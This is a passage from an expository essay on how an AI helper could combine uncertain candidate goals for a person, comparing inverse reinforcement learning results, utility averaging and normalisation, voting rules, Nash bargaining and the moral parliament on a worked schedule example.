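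Variety of this kind can remove ambiguity that longer observation can't. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that behaviour under fixed circumstances never separates reward functions that differ only by offsetting bonuses and penalties, as in the gym example, or in events that the best policy never brings about. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that some ambiguity survives unlimited feedback in one environment, even when the feedback includes comparisons and corrections. Two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove it, according to earlier work that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on. Rawat and Rust report a proof that different enough environments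 can make a reward function safe to use in a new environment even when they don't fully identify the function.

Villin and colleagues let a program choose which environment to watch an expert in next. After 100 demonstrations, they tested the inferred reward functions in 1,000 new environments. When the training environments differed from one another about equally, the worst loss was 0.18 if the program had watched the expert in only one environment and 0.03 if it had chosen among them. Taking the environments in turn did nearly as well (also 0.03), so almost all the gain came from variety. Choosing helped more when the differences were uneven, with losses of 0.24 for watching in one environment, 0.20 for taking them in turn and 0.13 for choosing.

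In another test, the program often picked mazes with no route to any goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it didn't care where it was when it couldn't reach a goal. Observing a person during a week when the office and the gym are both closed might be informative in the same way.

Villin and colleagues assume that the expert is optimal apart from random noise of a known size. If that is wrong, their result has an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short. Kim and colleagues can tolerate worse demonstrators, but their second series worked because each demonstrator knew a different portal. One person tends to have the same blind spots everywhere. If they forget about sleep in every job, observing ten jobs reveals no more about how much they value sleep than observing one. The person's goals must also stay the same. If they cared about promotion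 at 25 and about their children at 40, the two periods give feasible sets whose intersection may contain neither goal.

The declared shortfall is also a difficulty, because the helper would have to know that last year the person got within, say, a tenth of the best possible result, measured by the goal it is trying to find. The person may be able to tell the helper this ("I was hopeless that spring"), but the helper can't learn it from the record. I expect variety to help most with errors of inexperience, which change from job to job, and least with lifelong habits, though nobody seems to have tested this on people.

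### Why a stronger helper meets more conflict

Suppose one candidate scores options by health and the other by career, and the person's only real choice has been between five, six and seven hours of sleep. Both candidates score these 4, 5 and 6, because tired people work badly, so it makes no difference which candidate is right. Then a helper arrives that can negotiate contracts and rearrange the household. It finds one schedule that scores 9 on health and 3 on career, and another that scores 3 on health and 9 on career. The candidates disagree about which schedule is better, so the helper has to know which candidate to follow.

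Kosoy's suggestions for making a helper better than its user include giving it more actions and observations than the user has and giving it faster computation. Both make new outcomes reachable, but the candidates' weights are based on the old ones. Similarly, Villin and colleagues' bound on the loss in a new environment has one part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and another that comes from features of the reward function that no observed environment tested. More demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce the second part.

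A stronger helper may also find a schedule worth 8 under both candidates, which beats seven hours of sleep under either one, so extra power doesn't always produce conflict. But it will look for such a schedule only if it is still considering both candidates. A helper that had dropped career, because the choice between candidates made no difference when the person was on their own, would pick the schedule worth 9 under the other candidate and 3 under career.

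### Counting near-copies once

A realistic list of candidates would contain many versions of health, each a separate utility function with its own weight. Some would count hours of sleep, others would count nights of at least seven hours, and only some would include dental health.

Suppose the list has one version of health, one of family time and four of career, all with equal description lengths. Before dividing by the total, health has a weight of 16, family time 4, and each version of career 8, which makes 32 for career. Career therefore has 62% of the total and health 31%. A helper that acts on the heaviest single candidate would choose health, although by its own weights the person is twice as likely to be pursuing some version of career as health.

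Adding the weights of the four versions of career is right if the person might hold any of them, but not if there are four only because whoever drew up the list was more interested in careers. Kosoy's formula partly prevents this overcounting because it gives less weight to more detailed versions, which take longer to describe. If each of the four needs two more bits than a single version of career would, each gets a quarter of the weight, so the four together weigh the same as the single version. A list written by hand doesn't prevent overcounting unless its author divides one weight among the versions.

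Labels are a poor guide to grouping candidates, since a version of health that emphasises the dangers of stress may favour the same schedule as family time. For a choice among A to E, the helper can group candidates by the schedule each one ranks first. Ignoring ties, this leaves at most five groups, however long the list is. This is Skalse and colleagues' test again, applied to working out the best schedule. Larian and colleagues similarly use a behavioural equivalence class, which contains all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

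How finely the helper should group candidates depends on how it will use them. If it only counts first choices, it only needs to compare first choices. If it uses whole rankings, there are 120 possible rankings of five schedules, and candidates with the same favourite can fall into different groups. If it adds up scores, even two candidates with identical rankings can differ in how low they score the last-placed schedule. The groups also change with the options. The two versions of health that differed only over night shifts belong together this year, until the helper finds a well-paid night job and adds it to the list.

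## Averaging the candidates and the problem of units

The most direct way to use several candidates at once is to average them, as the simplest version of Kosoy's design does. For each schedule, the helper multiplies each candidate's utility by that candidate's weight and adds the results. In the table, each candidate's scale runs from 0 for its worst schedule to 1 for its best.

| Schedule | U1, health (4/7) | U2, career (2/7) | U3, family time (1/7) | Weighted average |
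|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all for health | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B, all for career | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| C, mostly health and career | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| D, a light rearrangement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| E, all for family | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

C's average is 4/7 × 0.7 + 2/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.60. This is the highest average, although C is not the best option under any of the three candidates. A helper that acted only on the candidate with the most weight would choose A, which is ideal if the person cares most about health and worthless otherwise.

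### Planning for the average goal

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the helper can average the reward functions first and then plan for the average as if it were certain. It therefore doesn't have to work out how every possible plan would turn out under every candidate, which matters because a real year involves thousands of steps. In the paper's opening example, which resembles the person's year, an agent moves among a few states, and a high reward at any one of three would explain what it does.

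The proof takes a few lines. Let d(s) be the number of times a plan can expect to reach situation s, with later visits discounted. Under reward function Rᵢ, the plan's value is the sum of d(s) × Rᵢ(s) over all situations. Averaging over the candidates with weights wᵢ gives

Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ d(s) Rᵢ(s)] = Σₛ d(s) [Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ(s)]

The bracket on the right is the mean reward. Every plan's average value therefore equals its value under the mean reward, and the plan that is best on one side is best on the other. The same plan also has the lowest expected regret, where regret is how much a plan loses, by one candidate's lights, against the best plan for that candidate. The best achievable value under a candidate doesn't depend on which plan the helper picks, so subtracting from it changes nothing. (Ramachandran and Amir state the result for several ways of combining losses from different starting points.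 The argument works when the losses are simply added up; under other rules, a different plan can do better.)

They also prefer the mean to the single most probable reward function, because the distribution over reward functions usually has several peaks and no single peak represents it well. Ng and Russell's original algorithm amounts to choosing a peak under a particular prior.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended the result to continuous situations and trained a neural network that relies on it. The network learned from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. Because it minimised squared error, its predictions tend towards the mean reward given the behaviour, so a system of this kind averages its candidates without listing them. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations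 only showed the arm gesturing towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

One of the proof's two assumptions is that a point of reward means the same under every candidate. Schwarzer and colleagues could rely on this because a simulator supplied all their rewards. Ramachandran and Amir get a common unit implicitly, from the exponential formula for mistakes, in which a point corresponds to the same change in the odds whatever the person wants. But that requires the person to be equally reliable in pursuing every goal, a doubtful assumption much like the one behind Kosoy's weights.

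The other assumption is that the helper learns nothing more about the goal while carrying out its plan. If it learns more, its later actions depend on which candidate is right, so d(s) is no longer the same for all of them. If the person could tell the helper on the first of January which candidate was true, the helper would pick A, B or E accordingly and score 1 each time, compared with 0.60 for C. A helper that treats the mean reward as certain would never have a reason to ask.

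### How much the unit decides

Suppose someone records health in units half as large, so every number in its column doubles. The person's preferences under U1 don't change, but A now averages 1.14 and C 1.00, so the helper switches to A. Increasing the health numbers by anything more than 17% would have caused the same switch.

Multiplying family time by ten raises E's average to 1.43, ahead of D at 0.91 and C at 0.86, even though family time has a weight of only 1/7. Any multiplier above five puts E first.

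A candidate's weight and its unit enter the average only as a product. Doubling U1 therefore changes the ranking of schedules exactly as doubling its weight would, and in Kosoy's formula a doubled weight takes one more bit of competence. The 17% that separates C from A corresponds to less than a quarter of a bit. Kosoy's competence score doesn't depend on the unit, so it can't help to choose one. A careless choice of unit could therefore undo the effect of years of evidence that a helper had collected about the weights.

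In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) studied this kind of averaging, which takes one expectation over outcomes and another over utility functions. He warned that the resulting decisions depend on how each utility function is represented, and looked for the conditions under which they make sense.

Averaging can still rule some options out. Suppose the helper thinks that each of the three units could be wrong by a factor of up to two in either direction. Then A, B or C could come first, but D and E could not. B would win only narrowly, and only if all the errors favoured it. If the helper has no idea how the units compare, E could also come first.

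### Ways of fixing the unit

A normalisation is a convention that puts different utility functions on one scale. The simplest equalises their ranges by setting each candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. The utilities in the table are already scaled this way, so C has the highest average under range normalisation.

Another convention rescales the candidates to have equal variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Across the five schedules, the standard deviation is 0.392 for health, 0.379 for career and 0.371 for family time. Dividing each column by its standard deviation and averaging as before gives C 1.55, A 1.46 and D 1.04. C comes first again, but the three columns already had nearly equal spreads, so the rescaling barely changed their relative weights.

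One can also use two outcomes that are the best and the worst under every candidate. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which is about medical decisions, describes the usual practice of giving these outcomes the values 1 and 0. Death is a common choice for the worst because it is presumed to be equally bad for everyone. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) explains how a question about a gamble then places any other outcome between the two. If a person is indifferent between a year on schedule C and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, C has a utility of 0.9.

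When the candidates share the same best and worst outcomes, their average has a clear meaning. A schedule's utility under each candidate is equivalent to some chance of the best outcome, and the weighted average of those chances is also a chance of the best outcome. The candidates disagree about which of the five schedules is best, so the helper has to take its endpoints from outside them. It might use death as the worst outcome and a year in which health, work and family all go perfectly as the best. Suppose that on this scale the schedules span 0.2 under the health candidate but only 0.1 under each of the others, because serious illness is closer to death than a missed promotion is. Health then counts for twice as much relative to the others as it does in the table, and A comes first.

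That seems better grounded than declaring all the ranges equal, but the helper still has to assume that death is equally bad, and the perfect year equally good, whichever candidate is true. This assumption is easier to examine because the comparison between candidates now rests on two outcomes instead of five schedules.

### What happens when the menu changes

Range and variance depend on which options the helper is comparing. The next table shows the scores of A and C for different sets of options. F is a year of unpaid leave that wrecks the person's career and does nothing for their health or family, so it has utilities of 0, −1 and 0. The near-copies in the last row differ from B and E only in which train the person catches.

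| Menu | Range: A | Range: C | Variance: A | Variance: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| A and C only | 0.57 | 0.43 | 3.81 | 3.52 |
| A to E, and F | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1.46 | 1.38 |
| A to E, with two near-copies each of B and E | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 1.57 |

Adding F to the menu moves the helper from C to A, even though F is no better than any other schedule under any candidate. F doubles the range of the career candidate, which halves C's normalized career advantage over A. When only A and C are available, both methods give every candidate an equally large gap between A and C, so A wins by weight, 4/7 to 3/7. The near-copies don't change the ranges, but they do change the variances, which depend on how many similar options there are. Shared endpoints outside the menu pass all these tests, because the scale doesn't change when the helper adds or removes options.

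*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the term "narrow" for methods that reset the scale for each decision, and proves that all of them can produce cyclic choices. Suppose three candidates have equal weights. Health ranks three plans X, Y, Z, career ranks them Y, Z, X, and family time ranks them Z, X, Y. Offered two plans at a time, the helper picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

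A helper using narrow variance normalisation can also accept a series of offers that is bad under every candidate. Suppose there are three equally weighted candidates and three successive offers. Each offer gains 1 point under two candidates and loses 3 under the other, which is a different candidate each time. Narrow variance normalisation rescales the gains and losses within each decision to the same size, so the two gains outweigh the one loss and the helper accepts every offer. Together, the three offers lower utility by 1 point under every candidate. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that this kind of failure affects several rules for moral uncertainty that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation.

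As a remedy, *Statistical normalization methods* favours a "broad" method, which sets each scale once, using all the menus that someone might face and how likely each was before any evidence came in. Under a fixed scale, the helper would turn down each of the three offers, because a loss of 3 outweighs two gains of 1. A broad scale also allows one decision to matter more than another. For someone's health, choosing between two desks could be trivial and choosing between day and night shifts could be serious, but a narrow method would treat both as equally important. However, a broad method requires somebody to supply the probabilities of all those menus, and the effect of the near-copies then depends on how likely each version of B was to turn up.

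### Should every candidate have an equal say?

*Statistical normalization methods* argues for equalising the variance of theories rather than their range, because theories with equal credence should have equal influence. Equalising ranges gives too much influence to a theory that sorts almost everything into two groups. In the paper's example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as serious as the difference between the two ends of the utilitarian scale, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. A candidate utility function that depended only on whether the person was home by six would have a similar advantage over one that distinguished many degrees of health.

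There are also two formal arguments for variance. One treats a candidate's scores for the five schedules as a point in five-dimensional space. A candidate that rates all schedules equally has no influence on the choice, so a candidate's influence can be measured as its distance from the nearest point where all five scores are equal. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation (for health it is √5 × 0.392, or about 0.88), so candidates with equal influence have equal variances. This result depends on using straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference along any one dimension, the same argument supports equalizing ranges.

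The other argument concerns giving one candidate slightly more weight without knowing how the rest of the weight is divided. Under variance normalisation, the expected gain, as measured by that candidate, is the same whichever candidate gets the extra weight. If one counts only how often the extra weight changes the decision, and not how much the change is worth, the argument favours a different convention, under which the average utility gap between two options is the same for every candidate.

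These arguments come from the literature on moral uncertainty, where the corresponding rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory, and the rule averages this across theories, weighted by one's credence in each. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the rule for cases "when it is possible" to apply it, which excludes those where the theories share no unit. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses variance voting, which is variance normalisation followed by averaging, for theories that measure gaps between options but cannot be compared with one another.

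Comparing theories can be hard even when they seem to share a subject. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If halving the average would quadruple the population, total utilitarianism requires it and average utilitarianism forbids it. Which theory makes the wrong choice a bigger mistake depends on where we assume the two agree. If we assume they agree about the value of worlds containing a single person, total utilitarianism dominates every decision in a world of billions, whereas average utilitarianism dominates if we assume they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

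The helper's problem has the same form. It has weights and utility functions with arbitrary units, and if the weights express its ignorance, at most one of the candidates is right. But all its candidates describe one person, so they may share a part, such as the same dislike of toothache, that the helper can use as a common unit. If the health lost by moving from A to C is as bad as ten toothaches under U1, and the career gained is as good as avoiding five under U2, the helper has a rough exchange rate between the two functions. This can go wrong in the same way as the one-person world, since a person who lived for their career might also mind toothache less.

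The case for an equal say is weaker for a single person, however, because giving a hypothesis little influence isn't unfair to it. Suppose that if U3 were true, the person would be only mildly happier on E than on A, whereas if U1 were true, A would spare them years of illness. A helper should want to know about this difference, but range and variance normalisation both erase it. Even the writers who developed the principle of equal say disagree about whether it bears on how theories actually compare. A shared outcome or a shared part looks like a better basis for the unit when the helper can find one, and equal variance seems a reasonable fallback when it can't. Voting and some forms of bargaining avoid the comparison altogether, because voting uses only rankings and those forms of bargaining give the same answer in any unit.

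### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

The health-minded and career-minded versions of the person never exist side by side, so comparing what each would gain is much like comparing two people. Economists have a classic result about adding up the utilities of different people. In 1955, John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all have preferences that fit expected utility, and an observer who chooses on their behalf and whose preferences fit it too. If the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, the observer's utility function must have the form

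W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

If the observer also prefers a prospect whenever some members prefer it and none object, the numbers a₁ to aₙ can all be positive.

Putting candidates in place of people turns this into an argument for averaging. It is a modest demand that a helper agree with the candidates whenever they all agree, and if the helper also follows expected utility, it can only rank options by a weighted sum of the candidates' utilities. A gamble with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of E has expected utilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.44, which beats D's 0.4 under all three candidates. So for any positive a₁, a₂ and a₃, either C or E scores higher than D. Anyone who favors D because it is decent under every candidate has to give up one of Harsanyi's conditions, most plausibly the requirement that the helper follow expected utility.

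The theorem does not determine the sizes of a₁, a₂ and a₃. Doubling U1 and halving a₁ leaves the choices unchanged, and the conditions don't connect a₁ to the evidence that the person values health. If the helper wants the evidence to count, each a must be the candidate's weight multiplied by how much one of its units matters, and the theorem gives no way to separate these two factors.

It also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. As *Statistical normalization methods* notes, when people's beliefs differ, no coherent set of group preferences can always respect unanimous choices. Candidates may also come with different beliefs, as with the person who never insures their house. A helper that averages goals therefore has to judge the schedules by its own beliefs, even if that sometimes means overruling a choice that every candidate favors under its own beliefs.

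### Averaging over every possible goal

Three candidates are a convenience. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, takes a weighted sum over every possible utility function. His aim is to give preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy preferences as far as possible, a definition that applies to a purely physical world, so he works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. The welfare of a structure in such a world is

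U = Σᵤ P(u | structure) × u(h)

where h is the whole history of the world. P(u | structure) comes from Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short programs and a likelihood that rises when the structure serves u unusually well. Those are roughly the ingredients of Kosoy's weights. But for Oesterheld the sum doesn't estimate a hidden true goal, since the structure is all there is. He regards the weighted sum as the closest thing to an actual utility that a physical object can have.

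The utility function that rates all outcomes equally would outweigh health under Kosoy's formula, but in an average it adds the same amount to every option and so doesn't change which is best. Oesterheld expects rocks and other aimless structures to have mostly utility functions of this kind, and so to have no effect on which option is best.

Units cause more trouble, because u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts for more in a sum. Oesterheld points this out and sets the problem aside. With a simplicity prior and no limit on the size of utilities, the weighted sum has no finite value. Multiplying a utility function by 2ⁿ adds only about 2 log₂ n bits to its program, so its weight falls by a factor of around n² while its utilities grow by a factor of 2ⁿ. Keeping utilities between 0 and 1 prevents this. Oesterheld mentions that range as an especially suitable choice, and Kosoy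 assumes it. But u and u/2 can both fit within it, and how much each counts still depends on the programming language.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume no prior knowledge of what the person wants and look for the centroid, or average point, of the feasible set. By the same reasoning as Ramachandran and Amir's, planning for the centroid minimises average regret over the set. The obstacle is again scale. A reward function that explains an optimal person's behaviour still explains it after doubling, so the set is unbounded and has no average until someone bounds it.

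The usual way to bound the set of candidate reward functions is to keep every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies, making them optimal more often than others when a reward function is drawn at random from the bounded set. They instead limit how much the best policy can be worth and how much value a single departure from it can lose. With those limits, every policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is equally likely to be the best one. This holds in the environment where the person was observed but may fail in a new one.

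The centroid then has a simple form. If the person is optimal, it gives a reward of 1 to each action they take in a situation they visit and 0 to each action they pass up there. If their mistakes follow the exponential formula, an action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of their most common action in that situation. For someone who runs on three evenings out of four and works on the other, running gets 0 and working gets −1.1.

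So the average of all the goals that fit a person's behaviour is close to the goal of doing what they already do. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls, so that the action for "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policy still tended to repeat the expert's actions and resembled one designed to mimic the expert. Averaging can smooth out random lapses, since the runner's centroid recommends running every evening. But it can't usefully advise on night shifts, because Lazzati and Metelli's method gives every action the same reward in situations that an optimal person never enters. To do more than correct random lapses, a helper has to rely on what it assumed about the person's goals before observing them, such as a preference for simple goals or a short list of possible goals that includes health.

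## Voting and bargaining among the candidates

Averaging needs an exchange rate between health, career and family time. A helper without one could follow the candidate with the most weight and ignore the others. Health has the most weight, so the helper would choose A. Philosophers call this rule "my favourite theory" when the candidates are moral theories, and Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in 2014.

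As with the near-copies of career, the result depends on how the helper divides up its list. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, split evenly among ten versions, and 10% sure of egoism. Each version has only 9%, so egoism wins, even if all ten versions forbid what egoism recommends. Splitting health into three equally likely versions would likewise make the helper switch to B.

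Gustafsson and Torpman's answer was to count two theories as one if you are certain never to face a choice on which they disagree. That doesn't help with the two versions of health that differ over night shifts, because the person might someday be offered a night job. Gustafsson suggests that a bias against theories with arbitrary details may be justified, since arbitrariness counts against a theory. This is less convincing for a person's goals, because nobody expects them to be free of arbitrary details.

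He has since abandoned the rule for a different reason. Suppose health and career start with equal weights, and news will soon raise one of them to 60%. If the news favours health, the helper will choose between an option worth 5 for health and 1 for career and an option worth 4 for both. If it favours career, the two goals will be swapped. A helper that follows its favourite takes the 5 each time. If health is the true goal, the news favours health 60% of the time, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The same holds for career. Always taking the other option is worth 4 whichever goal is true, so the helper's plan is worse under both candidates. The argument doesn't require comparing a point of health with a point of career. It matters for any helper that keeps learning about the person, because the helper's favourite can change.

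### Voting by weight

The helper can avoid the problem with near-copies by counting support for options instead of for candidates. Weighted majority voting compares the schedules two at a time, and each candidate casts votes equal to its weight for the schedule it ranks higher. A beats each of the others with at least 4/7 of the votes, so A wins again.

Once a candidate has more than half the votes, the others have no effect on the choice. If C scored 0.99 under all three candidates, A would still win, even though choosing C would barely lower the score under health and would bring the scores under career and family time close to their maximum.

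The result changes abruptly when the weight on health falls below half. Suppose the weights are 49% for health, 34% for career and 17% for family time. C beats A by 51 to 49, because it scores higher on both career and family time, and it beats B, D and E by wider margins. In the original example, reducing competence by less than half a bit would bring the weight on health down to the point where this happens.

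Majority voting can also produce a cycle, as with the three plans X, Y and Z in the last section, where no plan beats both of the others. A maximal lottery deals with this by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Let m(x, y) be the weight of the candidates that rank x above y, minus the weight of those that rank y above x. A lottery that gives each option x the probability p(x) is maximal if, for every option y,

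Σₓ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0

No option beats the maximal lottery on average. For X, Y and Z with equal weights, each plan gets a probability of one third. An option that beats all the others gets a probability of 1, so among the five schedules the maximal lottery always selects A.

The Borda rule scores each schedule by its place in every candidate's full ranking. With five schedules, the top one gets 4 points, the second gets 3 and so on, and tied schedules share their points. After weighting by candidate, C gets 2.86 points and A gets 2.50, so the helper chooses C. But if someone adds two copies of A that are very slightly worse for health, the copies rank between A and C under the health candidate. This widens A's lead over C under that candidate, and A now wins overall by 4.07 to 3.71.

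Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, object to voting because it suits theories that only rank options. Utility functions also measure the gaps between options, and a helper that lets the candidates vote discards this information. Bargaining uses the gaps without needing a common unit across the candidates.

### Nash bargaining

In a bargaining problem, several parties could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. The disagreement point is what each would get if the talks failed. John Nash's solution multiplies the parties' gains over that point and picks the agreement with the largest product. To let the candidates' weights count, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version with weights as exponents:

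N(x) = (U1(x) − d₁)^(4/7) × (U2(x) − d₂)^(2/7) × (U3(x) − d₃)^(1/7)

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the disagreement point's utilities under the three candidates. An option is eligible only if its utility under each candidate is at least as high as the disagreement point's.

If the disagreement point for every candidate is 0, the score of its worst schedule, the product is 0.7^(4/7) × 0.6^(2/7) × 0.2^(1/7) = 0.56 for C and 0.40 for D. The other three schedules have a product of 0 because each gives two candidates no gain. C wins, and no lottery over the five schedules has a higher product.

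Doubling the health numbers doubles every gain in health, which multiplies every schedule's product by 2^(4/7), or about 1.49, and leaves the order of the schedules unchanged. Adding a constant to the health numbers changes nothing, because the subtraction removes it. Near-copies of a candidate don't change the order either. If the helper splits career into four identical versions, their exponents still add up to 2/7.

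The logarithm of the product is the weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms rise steeply near zero and then flatten out, so the rule favours options that give every candidate some gain. But this can lead it to reject a good compromise because of a very unlikely candidate. Suppose the helper adds a fourth candidate with a weight of one in a thousand, under which C is the worst schedule. C's product falls to zero, so the rule rejects the best compromise because of a goal that the person almost certainly doesn't have. Allowing lotteries fixes this, since a tiny chance of another schedule gives the fourth candidate a small gain and barely reduces the others' gains.

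### Where the bargaining starts

In a negotiation between a union and an employer, the disagreement point is what happens if they fail to agree. Candidate utility functions don't negotiate, so they have no natural disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat it as a choice, judged by whether the results are sensible. They suggest using the worst available score for each theory, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its weight, or an outcome from outside the problem, such as doing nothing.

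The table shows the Nash bargaining solution for each of five disagreement points. The last is a year of illness so serious that it is worse for health than the worst schedule by ten times the gap between the best and worst schedules.

| Disagreement point | Utilities (U1, U2, U3) | Best single schedule | Best when lotteries are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each candidate's worst score | 0, 0, 0 | C | C |
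| Each favourite with probability equal to its weight | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | C | 95% C, 5% A |
| Schedule D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | D | 73% C, 27% E |
| Schedule A | 1, 0, 0 | A | A |
| A year of serious illness | −10, 0, 0 | C | 67% B, 33% E |

If the helper would fall back on A, no other schedule is eligible, because all the others score lower on health. If failure to agree would mean serious illness, avoiding it is already an enormous gain for health, and improving the schedule further adds little to the logarithm of that gain. If lotteries are allowed, the product is then highest when all the probability is split between B and E, and the schedule is certain to be the worst one for health, the most likely candidate. The weights and utility functions are the same in every row, so anyone who uses Nash bargaining to recommend C has to defend the disagreement point first.

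A fixed disagreement point protects the bargaining result from irrelevant options. Adding F, the year of unpaid leave, changed the choice under range normalisation from C to A. F is worse than some other schedule for one candidate and better for none, so it cannot win the bargaining, and it has no effect if the disagreement point is fixed. But if the helper sets that point at each candidate's worst available score, F lowers the score for career and so moves the point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from undominated options, those that cannot be improved for one theory without loss to another. They point out that averaging can also set its scales from the undominated options, so neither method has an advantage here.

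*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a variant that first gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence. With 35 free hours a week, health would get 20, career 10 and family time 5, and the parties could then trade. This is a natural starting point for hours or money, but it is harder to apply to five fixed schedules, because a fixed schedule can't be divided into shares.

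### The lottery that beats D

D is an appealing fallback because it scores 0.4 under every candidate. With D as the disagreement point, no other single schedule is eligible, because each scores below D under at least one candidate. Even C falls short on family time. But the earlier lottery, with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of E, beats D for every candidate. Nash bargaining raises the chance of C to 73%, which gives expected utilities of 0.51, 0.44 and 0.41. Health gains most, in keeping with its larger weight.

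Many people would choose D anyway. The lottery never gives the person a balanced year, only C, which leaves little time for the family, or E, which is as bad as any schedule for both health and career. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a similar worry using the example of James, a donor torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to the money spent on it, Nash bargaining from the worst available scores splits his budget in proportion to his credences. But under Nash bargaining, tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winning cause is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin.

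One can reply that the utilities already account for risk. A score of 0.4 for D under health means that a person with that goal would be indifferent between D and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of the worst schedule for health. Such a person would prefer the lottery to D. If someone still insists on D, its scores may be too low. Or they may want a decent result whichever candidate is true and however the draw comes out, a kind of caution that a rule based on expected utilities can't express.

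Following C for 36 weeks and E for 16 would avoid the gamble, but that is a sixth schedule with its own scores. After sixteen weeks away from projects, the person might lose the whole promotion rather than 30% of it.

Some designers rule out lotteries altogether. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for machines that have to consider several moral theories. It leaves out randomised policies for simplicity and because, "arguably, randomness is not acceptable in ethical decision making". The test case is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether another choice would have avoided violating a moral theory and was less likely to violate it. It then prefers the plan with the lowest probability of an outcome for which such a choice existed. The people responsible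 for the machine rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of giving them weights. For the five schedules, a strict order of priority with health at the top would again give A. A helper that bargains from D and accepts the ban on lotteries has to stay with D.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. He offered it as a metaphor and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". In Newberry and Ord's more definite version, delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before each votes for one option. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a lone delegate is worth bargaining with.

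In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman called Kira is choosing her dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. Under her favourite theory, she should choose the pork pie. The clam linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the lentil curry, which few delegates would rank first but none would strongly oppose.

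The person's parliament could have seven delegates, with four for health, two for career and one for family time. If they don't bargain, they expect a lottery over A, B and E that is worth 0.57 to health, 0.29 to career and 0.14 to family time. Option C is worth 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to them, so every delegate gains if they all agree to vote for it.

The agreement has to be binding because, if six delegates vote for C, the seventh does better by voting for its own favourite, whichever candidate it represents. If they all do this, they are back to the lottery over A, B and E. The agreement also depends on deceiving the delegates. If the four health delegates knew that the most votes would win, they could simply vote for A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the deception and reply that, since the delegates are imaginary, we can stipulate what they believe.

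Supporters of the parliament count among its advantages resistance to fanaticism, in which a very improbable theory dominates because it assigns enormous stakes. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a human could dominate an average even with a tiny credence, but in a parliament it gets only its share of delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find Nash bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than averaging, though not immune, since the likelier theory has a weaker bargaining position if the disagreement point is terrible for it. They call this greater resistance the most plausible reason to resist their tentative verdict that at least one version of averaging is better than bargaining. That reason has less force for a helper whose candidates all use a scale from 0 to 1, because no candidate can then assign enormous stakes.

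### Several choices, and weights that change

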